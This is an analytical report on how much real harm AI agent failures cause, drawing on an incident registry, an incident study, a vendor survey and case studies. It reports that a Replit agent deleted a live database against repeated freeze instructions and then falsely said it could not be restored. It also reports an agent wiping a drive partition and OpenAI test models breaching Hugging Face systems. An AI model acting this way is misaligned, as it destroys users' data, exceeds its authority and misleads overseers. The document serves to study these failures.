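The most common kind of failure need not be the most harmful. A few missed handovers, for example, can cost a bank more than hundreds of needless ones. Public records show that both execution failures and hallucinations have done real harm, but not which has done more. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 487 events involving AI agents and records real harm in 184 of them. Most of the others are demonstrated security weaknesses that are not known to have harmed anyone.

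### How Kumar and colleagues built the registry

They searched 17 kinds of sources, including incident databases, security advisories, academic papers, and press and court records, and found 602 candidates. The same event often appeared in several places, so they looked for candidates that shared an identifier, source, quotation or date, or had similar titles. A curator reviewed each proposed match, and merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

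Each record needs a working link and an exact quotation that establishes the event. Kumar and colleagues set aside another 52 leads because they couldn't retrieve a source. A quotation proves only that someone made a claim, and 30 of the records rely on secondary reports.

One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person then checked all 487 records. The second person could see the labels, which makes agreement more likely, so the researchers don't report a kappa. They also disclose a conflict of interest because of their employer's business, which is selling security products for agents.

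In the registry, an event counts as real harm only if a real party suffered a consequence. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but the registry lists this as a demonstrated weakness because there is no documented harm to a customer.

### Harm by route of disclosure

The share of records with real harm depends almost entirely on how the event became public:

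| How the event became public | Records | With real harm | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 38% |

In a responsible disclosure, somebody reports a weakness in a product so that the maker can fix it. These disclosures rarely involve a victim, but reported safety failures usually do, because an agent that deletes a database is much more likely to make the news than one that nearly does.

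Kumar and colleagues conclude that the overall 38% mainly reflects the mix of disclosure routes rather than the risk of using an agent. If security researchers had disclosed another 200 weaknesses, two of which had done real harm, the share would have fallen to 186 of 687, or 27%, even though no agent had become safer. Leaving out disclosures and demonstrations raises the share to 179 of 202, or 89%.

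Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 81 (24%) involved real harm. One independent security research site was the first source for 75 of the 336, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Excluding them raises the share with real harm to 31%.

The 92 safety failures are the closest match to ChatSee's collection because they also happened without an attacker. They include destructive commands and posts the agent published without being asked. A company that tests its agent only against attackers would miss such failures. InjecAgent, a well-known security test, has 1,054 cases, all involving an attacker's instruction.

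### Whether the agent or a person acted

Real harm occurred in 33% of the cases where the agent itself acted (124 of 380) and in 86% of those where a person acted on its output, for example by following bad advice (31 of 36). The published counts don't separate hallucinations from execution failures, so this is the nearest comparison.

More of the harmful records involve an agent acting (124) than a person following an agent's advice (31), the reverse of the ranking that makes advice look more dangerous. Like ChatSee's shares, neither comparison estimates risk, because nobody knows how often agents acted, or people followed their advice, without harm.

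The gap between 33% and 86% also comes largely from the disclosure routes. Of the 336 records where a generative system acted, 242 (72%) are disclosures or demonstrations. Of the 36 records where a person acted, at most 6 are, because 30 are harmful cases from the other two routes. When disclosures and demonstrations are excluded, real harm occurred in 78 of the 94 remaining cases where a generative system acted (83%), close to the 86% for records where a person acted.

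The same pattern appears with autonomy. Real harm occurred in 8% of the records for assistants, the least autonomous generative systems, and in 54% of those for fully autonomous ones. But among attacks in the wild and safety failures alone, it occurred in 6 of 7 records for assistants and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous systems. Seven records are too few for a useful comparison, and the registry is not good evidence that autonomy caused the difference between 8% and 54%.

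The registry leaves out many failures of plain chatbots, because a record must involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or document retrieval. It therefore probably underrepresents harm from hallucinations. Each event gets one record, however many victims it had, and information on financial losses was too patchy to analyze, so even a complete count of harmful records wouldn't show which kind of failure did the most harm.

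### Few handover failures in public records

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied a larger set of public incidents. (This is a different team from the one that studied Alibaba.) They took 695 cases from two incident databases, keeping only those where a deployed system had caused an actual failure or harm to people using or encountering it. They define agents broadly, so the set includes many chatbots. An incident could have more than one of their 12 failure modes, which include:

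| Failure mode | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Went beyond what the user had delegated | 261 | 38% |
| Left users unable to tell where information came from | 224 | 32% |
| Made an error that nobody noticed in time | 152 | 22% |
| Kept going after an attempt to stop it or hand over to a person | 42 | 6% |
| Left damage that users couldn't repair | 42 | 6% |

The 6% for failed interventions and handovers is far below ChatSee's 31.1% for resolution and escalation, but the categories differ. Wang and colleagues' category covers only cases in which somebody recognizes the problem and tries to stop the agent or reach a person, so it might not include ChatSee's bank customer.

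A customer whose chat goes unresolved after a failed handover is unlikely to appear in an incident database, because the databases draw on media reports and such chats are rarely news. A thousand customers who each lose $50 could together lose more than the victim of a famous incident without any journalist hearing of them. The low number of handover failures in these databases is therefore weak evidence that such failures do little harm.

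Wang and colleagues give a good reason to expect some execution failures to be especially harmful. A company can correct a false statement, but an action may destroy what the company needs to undo it. In one incident, a user wanted Google's Antigravity agent to clear the cache of a single project. The agent deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

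False statements can be expensive too. The same set of incidents includes an A$440,000 report that Deloitte produced for an Australian government department. The report contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, and an academic outside the firm found the errors only after publication.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want, deleted a live database. The database belonged to an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, his community for people in the software business. SaaStr reports that the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

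Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes and repeated this in eleven warnings in capital letters. According to Fortune (2025), the agent later reported that it had run commands without permission after its database queries came back empty. This was an execution failure because the agent took an action that its instructions ruled out.

The agent's admission isn't a reliable explanation of why it ran the commands, since a model can produce a plausible reason without access to the real one. The extent of the damage is easier to explain. Replit used one database for both development and live data, so an agent working on the app could also delete the records the finished app depended on, which Lemkin's team hadn't realized.

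The agent then told Lemkin that the database couldn't be restored, although Replit had a function for doing so. SaaStr says that the agent couldn't read Replit's internal documentation on backups, which may explain the mistake. Lemkin could have lost the data permanently if he had believed the agent, but he recovered it manually, so the lasting loss seems to have been mostly time and trust.

A reviewer who could assign more than one label would therefore call the incident both an execution failure and a hallucination. The deletion caused the immediate harm, and the false statement nearly made it worse.

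Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several remedies within days:

- Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones.
- It would make restoring an earlier version easier.
- The agent would be able to read the documentation on backups.
- A planning mode would let users discuss changes without risking their code.

The separate databases are the most important of these, because they protect live data even from an agent that ignores its instructions. Lemkin's eleven warnings were only text in a prompt, and the model could fail to follow them. This supports ChatSee's view that the software around a model matters, although a model that followed instructions more reliably might also have prevented the deletion. SaaStr notes that the planning mode still wouldn't truly enforce a freeze on code changes.

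### Air Canada's false refund policy

The Air Canada case is older and involved a much simpler system. On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But it linked to a page stating that the policy didn't cover requests made after the trip.

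Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within a week. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after months of emails an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused to pay.

Before the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal rejected this, because a company is responsible for all the information on its website, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in Canadian dollars:

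$650.88 in damages + $36.14 in interest + $125 in fees = $812.02

The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. (The individual amounts in the decision actually give a difference of $670.88, so the award seems to be $20 too low.)

The reply counts as a hallucination, but a language model may not have invented it. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place shortly before the release of ChatGPT. An employee could have written the wrong answer into a script. If so, Air Canada would need to correct the script, and a better model would not help.

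One award of $650.88 is trivial for an airline, but an automated system can repeat a wrong answer about a policy to many customers, who have no obvious reason to doubt it. If 500 people had received that answer and each had a claim for the same amount, the total would be $325,440.

Staff handled Moffatt's complaint for months without resolving it, so the case also shows that reaching a person doesn't guarantee a resolution. The tribunal issued its decision about 15 months after the first refund request. Many customers would not have pursued a few hundred dollars for that long, and their losses would not have become public.

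### Why companies withdrew their agents

A company's decision to shut down an agent is another measure of harm, since the company presumably considers the problem serious. In Sinch's survey, exposure of personal data (31%) ranked above hallucination or brand risk (22%), but it is not entirely clear what these figures are percentages of.

Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) gives the survey question, which was whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". The first column of figures below shows the answers in Sinch's chart. The second recalculates them for only the companies that answered yes:

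| Answer | All who answered | Only those that answered yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes, due to leakage of personal or other data | 30.7% | 41% |
| Yes, due to hallucination or brand risk | 20.8% | 28% |
| Yes, due to lack of auditability | 16.8% | 23% |
| Yes, for another governance reason | 5.9% | 8% |
| No | 22.8% | |
| Don't know | 3.0% | |

The answers in the first column add up to 100%, so the 31% must be a share of a group that includes companies that had never withdrawn an agent. Among those that had, about 41% blamed data exposure. The "yes" answers add up to 74.2%, which matches the 74% that Sinch reports for companies with an agent in use, so the percentages are probably shares of those companies. Sinch's text gives 22% for hallucination or brand risk and its chart gives 20.8%, but the ranking is the same with either figure.

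Sinch's *When AI customer support fails, here's how you pay the price*, a newspaper article from June, wrongly presents the same numbers as 31% and 22% of "AI failure cases". The survey counted companies, not failures. The article also says that 62% of organizations had deployed agents. If that applies to all 2,527 respondents, about 1,570 companies had deployed an agent, and about 480 of them had withdrawn one over data exposure.

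The survey can't test ChatSee's ranking, because none of its answer options covers unresolved cases or missed escalations. A company that withdrew its agent for leaving customers without help would have to choose "another governance reason", or answer no if it didn't consider this a governance failure. Data exposure also doesn't fit neatly into ChatSee's main groups. An agent that reads out another customer's address hasn't hallucinated, because the address is real, and it may have completed every step of its task.

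Companies in the survey took data exposure seriously, as did the experienced users who rated the failures from Reddit. The ranking of causes varies by region, though. In North America, data exposure and hallucination tied as the leading cause.

Sinch also found that 81% of companies with fully mature guardrails had withdrawn an agent, compared with 74% overall. Sinch suggests that these companies notice more failures because they monitor their agents better. That is plausible, but they may also have more agents, and so more chances to withdraw one. If each agent independently had a 20% chance of being withdrawn, a company with six agents would have a 74% chance of withdrawing at least one, and a company with eight would have an 83% chance.

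According to Sinch's *About "The AI Production Paradox" research* (2026), an independent panel recruited the respondents in January 2026. All were responsible for AI communications strategy at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. Sinch paid for the survey and says it didn't direct the findings. But it sells communications infrastructure, and it concludes that the underlying problem is infrastructure, not AI.

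### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI said in July 2026 that models it was testing had compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). ChatSee cited the incident when it released its report the following week. Tarre quotes Sarukkai as describing a "failure class" in which an AI system pursues its assigned goal "through a strategy the operator never intended."

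The incident fits that description, since OpenAI had given the models a test to solve and breaking into another company's systems was not part of the assignment. But it fits poorly into the categories behind ChatSee's headline figures, because it was neither a hallucination nor a failure to resolve or escalate a customer's case. It could count as an execution failure if the term covers any wrong action, but ChatSee's own examples are missed steps and stalled workflows in ordinary business. OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the test, which a bank would have no reason to do with a customer-service agent.

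The incident probably happened too late to be in ChatSee's collection, which had more than 10,000 failures by June. If ChatSee added it as one failure, it would be less than 0.01% of the total, although it may have done more harm than thousands of unresolved chats.
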